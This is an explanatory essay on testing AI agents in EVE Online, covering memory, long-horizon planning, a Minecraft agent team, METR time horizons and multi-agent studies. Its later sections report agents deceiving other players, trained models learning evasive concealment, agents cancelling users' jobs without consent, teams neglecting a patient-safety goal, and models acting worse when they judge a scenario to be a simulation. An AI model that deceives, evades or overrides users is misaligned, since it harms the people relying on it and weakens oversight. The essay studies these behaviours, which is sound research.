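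The grading is also strict, because the agent must meet every requirement in a level, and levels have about 27 on average. If its mistakes were independent, an agent with a 98 per cent chance of meeting each requirement would pass only about 58 per cent of levels with 27 requirements. An agent can therefore fail because of one careless error unrelated to memory.

The software around the model made a large difference. The CLE Team ran the same six models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With two attempts, the models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than how they handle memory, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

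The CLE Team acknowledges that its results do not isolate the value of what agents carry from task to task. Isolating it would require a second run in which the agents start every task with empty notes. The exam also never returns to an earlier task, so it cannot yield a forgetting score. A test in EVE could fill both gaps. Researchers could teach an agent to mine, then to trade and fight, and send it back to the asteroid belt a month later, with its notes in half the runs and without them in the rest.

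### Google's research on continual learning

Moufarek and Bolton do not name any methods from DeepMind's wider effort to build systems that learn continually. Researchers elsewhere in Google have published two methods that directly address continual learning, though neither involves a game.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to a person who can no longer form long-term memories. Such a model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context window, but it stores nothing from the window permanently. The paper proposes a design called Hope, in which different parts of the network update at different speeds while the model is in use. The fast parts soon lose what they learn, while the slow parts retain it for longer.

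In EVE, a fast part of Hope might update every 500 tokens, or once a minute for the agent in the illustration, and learn where an enemy fleet is heading. A slower part might update every 720,000 tokens, or once a day, and learn how that enemy usually fights. This division is only an analogy, because Hope does not sort knowledge by subject and nobody has tried it in EVE.

Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope by having models learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. When an ordinary model learned one language after the other, it lost most of what it had gained. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as an ordinary model given only one of the languages. In another test, models learned new categories of text, such as types of customer request, in stages. Hope was more accurate than a model trained with elastic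 weight consolidation.

They also tested small models on questions whose answers depended on facts scattered through very long texts. Hope still performed well at 10 million tokens, or almost 14 days of the EVE agent's observations. It first needed training on this kind of question, and Behrouz and colleagues caution that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without that training. An EVE agent would not know in advance what it would later have to remember.

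Updating at different speeds delays forgetting but does not prevent it, because new and old knowledge still compete for the same weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add a phase in which the model receives little or no new input and works on what it already has. The model first gains new parameters in the parts that update more slowly. The enlarged model then learns to reproduce the knowledge of its smaller, earlier version. This resembles the remedy of separate parameters, except that the new parameters belong to a period of learning instead of a particular task.

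In the second part of the phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material about what it has recently read. Test copies of the model train on this material, and the model receives a reward when a copy's answers improve, so it gradually learns to write more useful material.

In one experiment, models studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions without seeing the text. They answered 31.9 per cent correctly before studying and 32.0 per cent after ordinary training on the passages. The full method reached 46.2 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material. Without dreaming, the full method's score fell to 36.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from dreaming. The experiment tested how well the models absorbed facts, but it did not test whether they kept them through later lessons, because they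 studied all the passages in a single round of training.

An agent in EVE would have to repeat the process many times, and small losses could add up. If it lost 1 per cent of its remaining mining skill in each round of training, and trained every night without practising mining again, it would have lost about a quarter of its original skill after 30 days. *Cortex* (2026), a separate study of moving knowledge from the context into the weights while preserving other abilities, leaves continual use across a series of tasks to future work.

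The agent would also need time to train. Researchers can pause the offline copy of the game, but on a live server the agent's enemies could attack while it trained. A second copy of the agent could keep watch, but it would have to record what happened, and the newly trained agent would have to read those notes before undocking.

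## Planning over weeks and months

An agent could use good notes to recall which ally let it down in January, but it has to plan to decide how much to spend that month on ships it will need in March. Planning gets harder as the result moves further into the future, partly because learning systems give distant rewards little weight and partly because small errors accumulate.

### Discounting a reward 30 days away

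Designers who discount later rewards choose a number slightly below 1, called the discount factor and written γ. The system then learns to increase this total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If each step lasts an hour and γ is 0.99, a reward 30 days away is 720 steps away and keeps only about 0.07 per cent of its weight (0.99⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.0007). A profit of 100 million ISK in 30 days would count for about 72,000 ISK now, so an agent would score higher by taking 100,000 ISK today and giving up the 100 million.

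Designers can raise γ to 0.999, at which the same reward keeps 49 per cent of its weight. But a month of unrelated events then obscures the effect of each decision. Suppose a new trade route adds 1 million ISK to an agent's monthly income, while luck typically moves that income up or down by 50 million. It would take about 20,000 one-month runs on each route to distinguish the difference from chance. With 5,000 copies of the game, each running fifty times faster than the live one, the runs needed to evaluate this one decision would take almost five days.

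An agent built on a language model can avoid some of this, because it can work out when a warship will be ready and compare its options without having tried them. Further training on short tasks would do little to improve this ability, because patience brings no reward in a task that ends after an hour.

### How errors accumulate and what checking changes

An agent that makes one decision an hour takes about six weeks to carry out a 1,000-step plan. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and cannot repair any mistake, the plan has about a 37 per cent chance of success (0.999^1,000). If it gets only 99 per cent of steps right, the plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

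If the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Early checks also save work. An agent that checks only at the end, and starts again if it finds a mistake, needs about 2,700 steps on average. If it checks after every 100 steps and redoes only the faulty part, it needs about 1,100.

The Salesforce agent that spent ten days reproducing a research result relied heavily on such checks. Before each experiment, it wrote down what would count as success and what result would make it stop early. A separate session of the model, with no access to the earlier conversation, reviewed its plans and evidence. Nijkamp and colleagues counted 30 of these reviews, which produced seven critical findings. In one case, the reviewer found that the automatic grader could accept work that had not solved the task.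 Before buying anything, an EVE agent could likewise record the mineral price at which it will cancel an order.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, like throws of a die, but an agent's mistakes often aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from OpenAI's older GPT-5. On tasks near the limit of its ability, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the last group. On tasks it always fails, the agent has to notice that its approach isn't working and then find a different one.

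### The Minecraft run

In October 2026, DeepMind described a team of agents that reached a distant goal despite constant mistakes. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents finished the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times.

Minecraft is a game of digging, building and fighting in a world made of blocks. Players generally count it as finished when they kill the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate region called the End. To get there, they have to make iron tools, build a portal to a fiery underworld called the Nether, collect materials from two kinds of monster, and use those materials to find and open a second portal. Faldor and colleagues divide the route into thirteen steps that depend on one another.

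Each player was a copy of the general coding agent that DeepMind also uses for software work, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The agent received no images and acted by writing short programs, for example to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, carried out the commands. The agent then read a text report of its position, health, possessions and any errors, and wrote the next program. Half of the programs ran for 33.5 seconds or less.

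The researchers gave the agents a single paragraph of instructions about the game, telling them to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules and to decide for themselves how to share the work. The agents also received the general instructions DeepMind gives its agents in every environment, which were to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory, report honestly and not exploit flaws in the environment. The researchers supplied no route and no ready-made Minecraft tools beyond the standard library, and did not intervene during the run.

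Ten minutes after the start, an agent named janesick proposed roles in the game's chat. Another, auratian, answered with a different plan within a minute. The team soon divided the work: gyldenia looked for food and supplies, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. They lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes. The agents coordinated with little conversation, exchanging 229 messages before the win, about one every seven minutes.

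They also shared notes and code. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A function containing the fix appears in 655 programs, across programs by all four agents. Another piece of shared code, which stopped leftover parts of an interrupted program, appears in 1,519 programs.

The team needed more than six hours to bring blaze powder, one of the materials for the second portal, back from the Nether. During that time, janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it. Once the team had enough to make Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the second portal when thrown, janesick threw two from different places, recorded their directions and calculated where the lines crossed. The estimate was 43 metres from the portal room. Then auratian drowned on the way there while carrying all twelve eyes needed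 to open the portal. Two teammates sent bulicame the exact location and the minute when the eyes would disappear, and bulicame recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

### The stalled dragon fight

The agents opened the second portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes, so the dragon took up more than half of the run. It killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they examined the dragon's internal state and wrote rules for the fight, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of one another. Dead players wake up in their beds, so this emptied the End, which made the game reset the dragon.

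These tactics did not solve the main problem, which was that ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed this out and realized that the team could reach the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to climb beside each pillar, then punch the crystal and dig back down. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes. Thirty-nine minutes later, bulicame struck the final blow against the dragon with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left.

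Minecraft guides explain the crystals, and Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about the game in training, but the team still spent almost eight hours refining its tactics before it dealt with the crystals. An agent in EVE could make the same kind of mistake over weeks, by steadily improving the defence of a supply route to a region its alliance should have abandoned.

### Checks for cheating, and the cost

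A fifth agent, the Observer, did not play. Its job was to compare the players' claims with the game's records and report any invented results or exploited flaws. It reported no cheating, and the researchers found none when they reviewed a sample of the logs. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it might have shared their blind spots. The main result doesn't depend on its judgement, though, because the server log records the win and none of the programs used a server command.

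The players also corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs falsely reported a success, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported coming back with blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In a plan that lasts for weeks, other agents might build on a false report long before anyone noticed it.

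Up to the win, the four players' tokens cost about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The whole session, including the Observer and a further day of play, cost about $810 at the introductory price. At the rate of spending before the win, a month of play by four agents would cost about $13,700. Forty such months, enough for a comparison like the one between agents with and without notes, would cost about $550,000.

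### What the Minecraft run leaves open

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, the first one they launched. A set-up that works only 30 per cent of the time could also have succeeded, so the result does not establish how reliable the team is. The run was also on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.

Control through code made the game easier in other ways. Mineflayer gave the agents information about blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and it planned their routes around obstacles. Even so, 22 per cent of the programs ended in an error. The agents already knew about Minecraft, so the run tested whether they could apply that knowledge over a long period.

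Mistakes also have smaller consequences in Minecraft than in EVE. The players came back after every death and could often recover what they had dropped. If each of the 605 deaths had destroyed a cruiser worth 10.5 million ISK, the team would have lost about 6.4 billion ISK. It would have had to sell more than 4,200 cruisers, at a profit of 1.5 million ISK each, to earn that back. The dragon also followed the same rules in every attempt, while an EVE alliance that had beaten off one attack would prepare for the next.

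### Running time, human work and game time

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

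The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

This figure is similar to the length of the Minecraft run only by coincidence. The Minecraft figure is how long the agents ran, whereas METR's is how long skilled people would need for the tasks. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than skilled people would. Game time differs from both measures, because much of it may pass while the agent waits.

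| Activity | Running time | Human work | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Minecraft run | 27 hours 14 minutes | 45 hours for a typical player | About 81 Minecraft days |
| A task at METR's 27-hour horizon | Usually several times less than 27 hours | 27 hours | None |
| Starting a month-long skill in EVE (illustration) | A few seconds | About a minute | 30 days |

Repeating a task does not make it longer in METR's sense. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could have divided the work. By that standard, mining the same asteroid belt in EVE for a year is a short task, while preparing an alliance for war is a long one because each decision depends on what the earlier ones achieved.

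The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If METR's estimates of those times are systematically too long or too short, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

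If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 170 hours, about a month of full-time human work, in roughly ten months. An agent with that horizon would still succeed at a month-long task only half the time. If a campaign required five such tasks in a row, and the agent could not recover from a failure, it would complete the campaign about 3 per cent of the time.

METR's standard tasks also have clear instructions and criteria for success, and models do worse when these are missing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

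Figures from everyday research work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On this work, agents became more likely to fail than succeed at roughly a tenth of the task length that METR found for the best public models, though the comparison is rough because the two organisations use different tasks and methods. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Planning a war in EVE is more like this work than like METR's standard tasks, because nobody can check whether a plan for the next month is good until that month arrives.

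### Half a year in charge of 20 vending machines

Simulated businesses also resemble EVE in that time passes and costs accrue whether or not the agent does anything useful, and money tied up in one purchase isn't available for the next. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent 40,000 yuan in starting money and 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days.

The machines stand in five types of place, including campuses, offices and housing estates, and share one warehouse. The agent chooses from 1,372 products and sets the prices. Orders take about three days to arrive, each restocking visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and goods expire after 30 or 90 days. Shi and colleagues based demand on six months of sales records from real machines, and the agent had to infer demand from its own sales. They measured success by the agent's final cash plus the cost of its unexpired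 stock.

For comparison, a simple program estimated demand from the past 30 days, allowed for delivery times and restocked the machines every week. It finished with about 211,000 yuan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 over three runs, and the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Every run made a profit, but those four models would have earned more by following the program's rules. The test did not include the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

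The agents also had less success over time. Shi and colleagues found that daily growth in assets was lower on days 136–165 than on days 16–45 in 13 of the 15 runs. Changes in season and in the agents' stock may explain part of the fall, so it doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. But some of the mistakes were clearly failures to learn. On day 163, an agent running on the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when the warehouse had only three left. It corrected the order, then made the same mistake five days later.

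Another agent, running on Kimi K3, had 2,158 unexpired units of a product that had not sold for weeks, and ordered 80 more. A third, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, paid 35 yuan to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the agent's visit the day before. None of these mistakes ended the business, whereas a single error ends the plan in the 1,000-step calculation. But these small, avoidable losses would add up over half a year. DeepMind could borrow the simple program as a baseline for EVE. Comparing an agent's profit with that of a script that builds cruisers whenever the selling price is well above the cost would show whether the agent's planning earned anything extra.

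AutoVend has no rival sellers or negotiations, so it tests stock management more than strategy. Its product catalogue also never changes. *MerchantBench* (2026), a test that simulates a year of online selling, argues that a long run is a poor test of coherence if the products and the demand for them stay the same. Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers to its simulated year, but language models play them, and *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that this adds variation between runs. EVE combines changing goods, changing demand and dishonest suppliers, and its players will also respond to what the agent does.

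### A campaign whose ships take weeks to build

In this example with invented figures, an agent plans for an alliance that wants to capture an enemy station on 1 March. The attack requires 20 dreadnoughts, which are large warships suited to destroying stations. The alliance needs two weeks to buy the minerals, two to buy and make the components, two to assemble the ships and one to move them into position. That takes seven weeks, so the agent has to begin by 11 January. Some of the pilots need five more weeks of training before they can fly a dreadnought, so they have to start by 25 January.

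On 11 January, the attack is 1,176 hours away. If the station is worth 100 billion ISK to the alliance, an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per hour would value it at only about 740,000 ISK, so it would never buy the first load of minerals.

A patient agent would compare the full value of winning, 100 billion ISK, with the costs. The minerals cost 20 billion, and the components and weapons bought later cost another 30 billion. An ally has promised to send a second fleet. The alliance has a 70 per cent chance of winning if that fleet comes and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. The agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that the ally will keep its promise. For simplicity, assume that the ships will be worth nothing after the battle. The expected value is then 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 billion, which is 15 billion more than the total cost, so the agent goes ahead.

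By 25 January the agent has bought the minerals, but component prices have risen, raising the remaining cost by a fifth, from 30 billion to 36 billion. The agent should still continue, because the ally remains committed and finishing the ships would cost 36 billion for an expected gain of 70 billion.

Suppose instead that prices have stayed the same but the ally has signed a truce with the enemy. Finishing the ships would cost 30 billion for an expected gain of only 20 billion. If the agent stops, it can sell the minerals quickly for about 12 billion. It should stop, and the 20 billion it has already spent should not affect the decision.

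The option to stop also makes the plan more valuable from the start. If the agent decides on 11 January to check two weeks later whether the ally has left, and to cancel if it has, the expected profit rises from 15 billion to 0.9 × (70 − 50) + 0.1 × (12 − 20) = 17.2 billion. This assumes that the agent would find out in time. If the ally kept its truce secret until the end of February, the check would miss it, so the agent should also look for other signs, such as whether the ally's own pilots have started training.

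The plan also has to allow for losses. Suppose the components travel in 20 loads, and pirates destroy one load in ten. The chance that all 20 arrive is only 12 per cent. If the agent sends 23 loads, the chance that at least 20 arrive rises to 81 per cent, and with 25 loads it rises to 97 per cent. The real odds would probably be worse, because pirates who have caught one valuable load will wait for the next. The agent would therefore have to change its route as well as send spares.

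Researchers could test this kind of planning in the offline copy, where seven weeks would pass in less than a day at fifty times normal speed. They could start 20 runs from the same saved moment, have a scripted ally leave in ten of them and raise component prices by a fifth in the other ten. A good planner would cancel the attack when the ally left and continue when prices rose. An agent that cancelled in all 20 runs would be overreacting to bad news, and one that never cancelled would be following its original plan regardless of events.

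## Agents among other agents and people

When the others in a world learn and adapt, a plan's value depends on how they respond to it. An ally planning to leave might stay if the agent offered it a share of the captured station, or leave sooner if it heard that the agent was also talking to the enemy, while a scripted ally would leave on the same day whatever the agent did. A plan that worked last month may also fail now because too many people saw it work.

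### When everyone else is learning too

Suppose an agent can haul cruisers along either of two equally long routes, and a pirate gang can watch only one of them. While the gang waits on the northern route, the agent should always go south. Once the gang notices, south becomes the worst choice. If the agent goes south on 80 per cent of its trips, a gang that knows this will wait there and catch it 80 per cent of the time. The agent can limit its losses to half its trips by choosing between the routes at random with equal odds. But if the gang hasn't noticed and is still waiting in the north, choosing at random loses half the cargo, while always going south would lose none. The best strategy therefore depends on what the gang has learned.

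An agent's own trades also move prices. Suppose a ship part costs 10 million ISK in a distant system and sells for 12 million at a trading centre. Each part the agent buys raises the purchase price by 50,000 ISK, and each part it sells lowers the sale price by the same amount. The first part earns 2 million, the second 1.9 million, and the twenty-first nothing. Twenty parts earn 21 million in total, rather than the 40 million they would earn if prices stayed fixed. If a thousand copies of the agent find the same price gap, they can earn at most 21,000 ISK each on average.

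Copies of an agent can also do damage together by reacting in the same way. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper from DeepMind, points to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. If every trading agent in EVE sold its minerals whenever the price fell by 10 per cent, one large sale could set off all the others.

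Many deals in EVE also involve bargaining. The manufacturer in the earlier example needs at least 10.5 million ISK for a cruiser, and a buyer whose alliance is at war might pay up to 13 million. Any price in between benefits both, but each has a reason to misstate their limit, and they lose the sale if both exaggerate too much. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A very capable agent could therefore take most of the gain in thousands of bargains with people without robbing or deceiving any of them.

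### Whether to rob a trading partner

Game theorists use a simple model to explain why traders keep their word when nobody can force them to. Two pilots exchange goods regularly, and in each deal either can deliver as promised or rob the other. The table gives the first pilot's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second pilot delivers | Second pilot robs |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
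| First pilot robs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they deal only once, robbery pays better whatever the other pilot does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Now suppose that after each deal there is a chance δ that they will deal again. The second pilot delivers until the first robs him, and from then on robs her every time. Her expected totals are:

always delivering: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

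robbing now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Delivering earns her at least as much as robbery when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another deal is 80 per cent, delivering earns her 15 points and robbery 9. At 40 per cent, delivering earns 5 and robbery about 5.7.

Throwaway characters lower the chance that the same two characters will meet again. Suppose the pilots' owners would deal again 80 per cent of the time, but after each deal the first owner has a 50 per cent chance of switching to a new character that her partner doesn't recognise. The same two characters then have a 40 per cent chance of meeting again, so robbery is worthwhile. An owner who always discards a character after a robbery faces no retaliation. Laboratories could create many characters, so researchers would have to decide whether an agent keeps one name permanently.

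Traders can protect themselves by asking strangers for a deposit. In the model, losing a deposit of 2 points would cancel a robber's gain from robbing an honest partner. EVE's courier contracts already let a customer demand collateral and keep it if the cargo doesn't arrive.

Permanent retaliation can also end a profitable partnership over a misunderstanding, for example if pirates destroy a shipment and the buyer mistakes the loss for theft. A more forgiving trader would keep the partnership but would also give thieves a second chance.

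Some language models do not weigh these considerations as the theory recommends. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports on repeated games in which OpenAI's models took little account of how much longer play would last. They became more forgiving in the final rounds, when a partner has the least reason to cooperate. A market full of such agents might stay peaceful until human players discovered that the agents were easy to rob.

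### The fall of the Band of Brothers

In the late 2000s the Band of Brothers, one of EVE's most powerful alliances, was fighting a long war against Goonswarm and its partners. In February 2009 a Band of Brothers director, a character called Haargoth Agamar, changed sides. Goonswarm used the powers of his position to dissolve the alliance and then registered its name. The members kept their ships but lost their claims to their star systems and the defences that depended on those claims. Over the following months, their enemies drove them out of Delve, their home region.

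The model helps explain why such betrayals are hard to deter. Someone who can dissolve an alliance might gain 50 points from a single betrayal instead of 5. The threat of retaliation then deters betrayal only if the chance of another deal is at least 96 per cent, because the condition is δ ≥ (50 − 3)/(50 − 1). Organisations need to give their officers power, and each new power makes betrayal more tempting. Agamar also wanted to join the other side, so an agent that judged people's loyalty by how much ISK they stood to gain might not have suspected him.

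The studio has long allowed such betrayals and scams that use the game's mechanics, and it generally doesn't restore what victims lose. It does forbid some tactics, such as impersonating its staff and preying on beginners in the starter systems. An agent could therefore follow the rules and still do things its developers would never accept from an assistant managing someone's savings.

### Agents that work for the same side

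A group of agents can also do harm when none of them is a traitor. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

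The experiment tested which of two incompatible goals the agents would sacrifice. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to reach the first target would have brought the average to $1,445.

Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Researchers could not have predicted these results by testing one agent, or even a team on one task.

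Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which group members leave a problem to one another. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. They explained much less in the recommender task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the only cause.

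The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Having the agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help.

A corporation of agents in EVE could fail in the same way. One agent might promise a neighbour safe passage while another guards the gate and a third maintains the list of targets. If the neighbour stays on the list, the guard will open fire even though all three agents followed their instructions.

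### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents that serve different people have the further problem of not sharing a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served all the users. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four kinds of task.

In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in all three arrangements, achieving 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

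Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high group score can hide the mistreatment of individual users.

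In another task, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message was in its context only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then met the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of ordinary reruns.

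Separate agents can do better than a single agent. In a task about booking urgent patients into a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. DeepMind's four Minecraft agents also worked well together, though they shared a goal and had no one else to satisfy.

An alliance in EVE could put one agent in charge of its shared ships and fuel, but rival alliances would never accept a common coordinator. Relying on a coordinator would also be dangerous, since an enemy who deceived it would gain as much as Goonswarm did from Agamar.

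### DeepMind's work on simulated societies

DeepMind researchers have studied cooperation in a much simpler setting. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest built on Concordia, a text-based simulator. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, join a strike, negotiate an alliance between two villages and play social games on a reality show.

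The organisers tested the agents in unfamiliar situations and with unfamiliar partners. In some runs, copies of a contestant's agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating around a few selfish outsiders. In others, one copy joined a group of strangers and had to adapt to their customs. The same design could test whether an EVE agent had learned to deal with anyone besides its own copies.

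The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents struggled most where they had to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. All ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. A more lasting finding is that several contestants' agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones.

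*Virtual Agent Economies* distinguishes between markets for AI agents that are sealed off from the human economy and permeable ones, where events on one side affect the other. The offline copy of EVE is almost completely sealed. If players could sell Frontier's currency for real money, Frontier would become permeable, and a crash among trading agents could cost people their savings.

DeepMind also wants outsiders to work on these problems. In June 2026 it joined four other organisations in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. It calls for realistic test worlds and for work on identity, reputation and commitment, which throwaway characters undermine.

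### Whether deceit in a game carries over

Testing agents in a contained world may reveal harmful conduct before anyone relies on them, but an agent trained to succeed in EVE may also learn that deceit works. Researchers had a similar debate about Cicero, a Meta system that reached human-level play in 2022 in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta trained Cicero to be honest, but that later researchers showed it deceived other players anyway.

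Casey and colleagues' own experiment supports the case for testing. Four agents in a Minecraft-based game each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in a room and 1 point each to two that share. An agent that enters the fourth, the death room, loses a point. One agent learns in advance which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. It could warn them and still get a food room for itself.

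The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The broad definition of deception includes keeping quiet, which Grok usually did. Opus 5 went further and proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs.

The game also let Casey and colleagues test remedies without putting anyone at risk. When they told all the players that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In a smaller open model, they eliminated deception by shifting the model's internal activity towards patterns associated with honesty.

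An agent that deceives others in a game will not necessarily do so elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined Gemini in artificial scenarios that tempted it to cheat, falsify records or blackmail someone. Gemini acted unethically more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation, and less often when it suspected a safety test. The study does not establish that these beliefs caused the behaviour. If they did, a Gemini agent's thefts in EVE could make it look more dangerous than it is, since EVE is a game. The agent could still do harm if it mistook a real task for a puzzle.

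Training raises a different concern from testing because it changes the model. The most direct evidence comes from *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), in which He, Li and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three games where some players hide their identity. In one of them, Werewolves, villagers try to find the killers among them. The models first imitated winning players and then learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on whether their side won.

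The main model learned to deceive in ways that were harder to disprove. After reinforcement learning, hidden players told fewer outright lies but more often accused someone they knew to be innocent. He and colleagues then tested the model outside the games, in conversations where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news:

| Response in the assistant conversations | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
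|---|---|---|
| Outright lies | 47% | 31% |
| Concealment or evasion | 27% | 45% |

The games did not significantly change the share of the model's answers that were truthful, but a habit of evasion carried over from them. Evasion is harder for a user to catch than a plain lie.

Cooperation transferred to a new opponent better than deceit did. The trained model won 57.2 per cent of its games on the side looking for the hidden players when it faced a model it had not trained against, up from 40.8 per cent before reinforcement learning. On the hidden side it won 37.5 per cent both before and after, although its results against its training opponent had improved greatly. The tricks it learned apparently worked only on that opponent. EVE's population is far more varied, so an agent trained there might learn more general forms of deceit.

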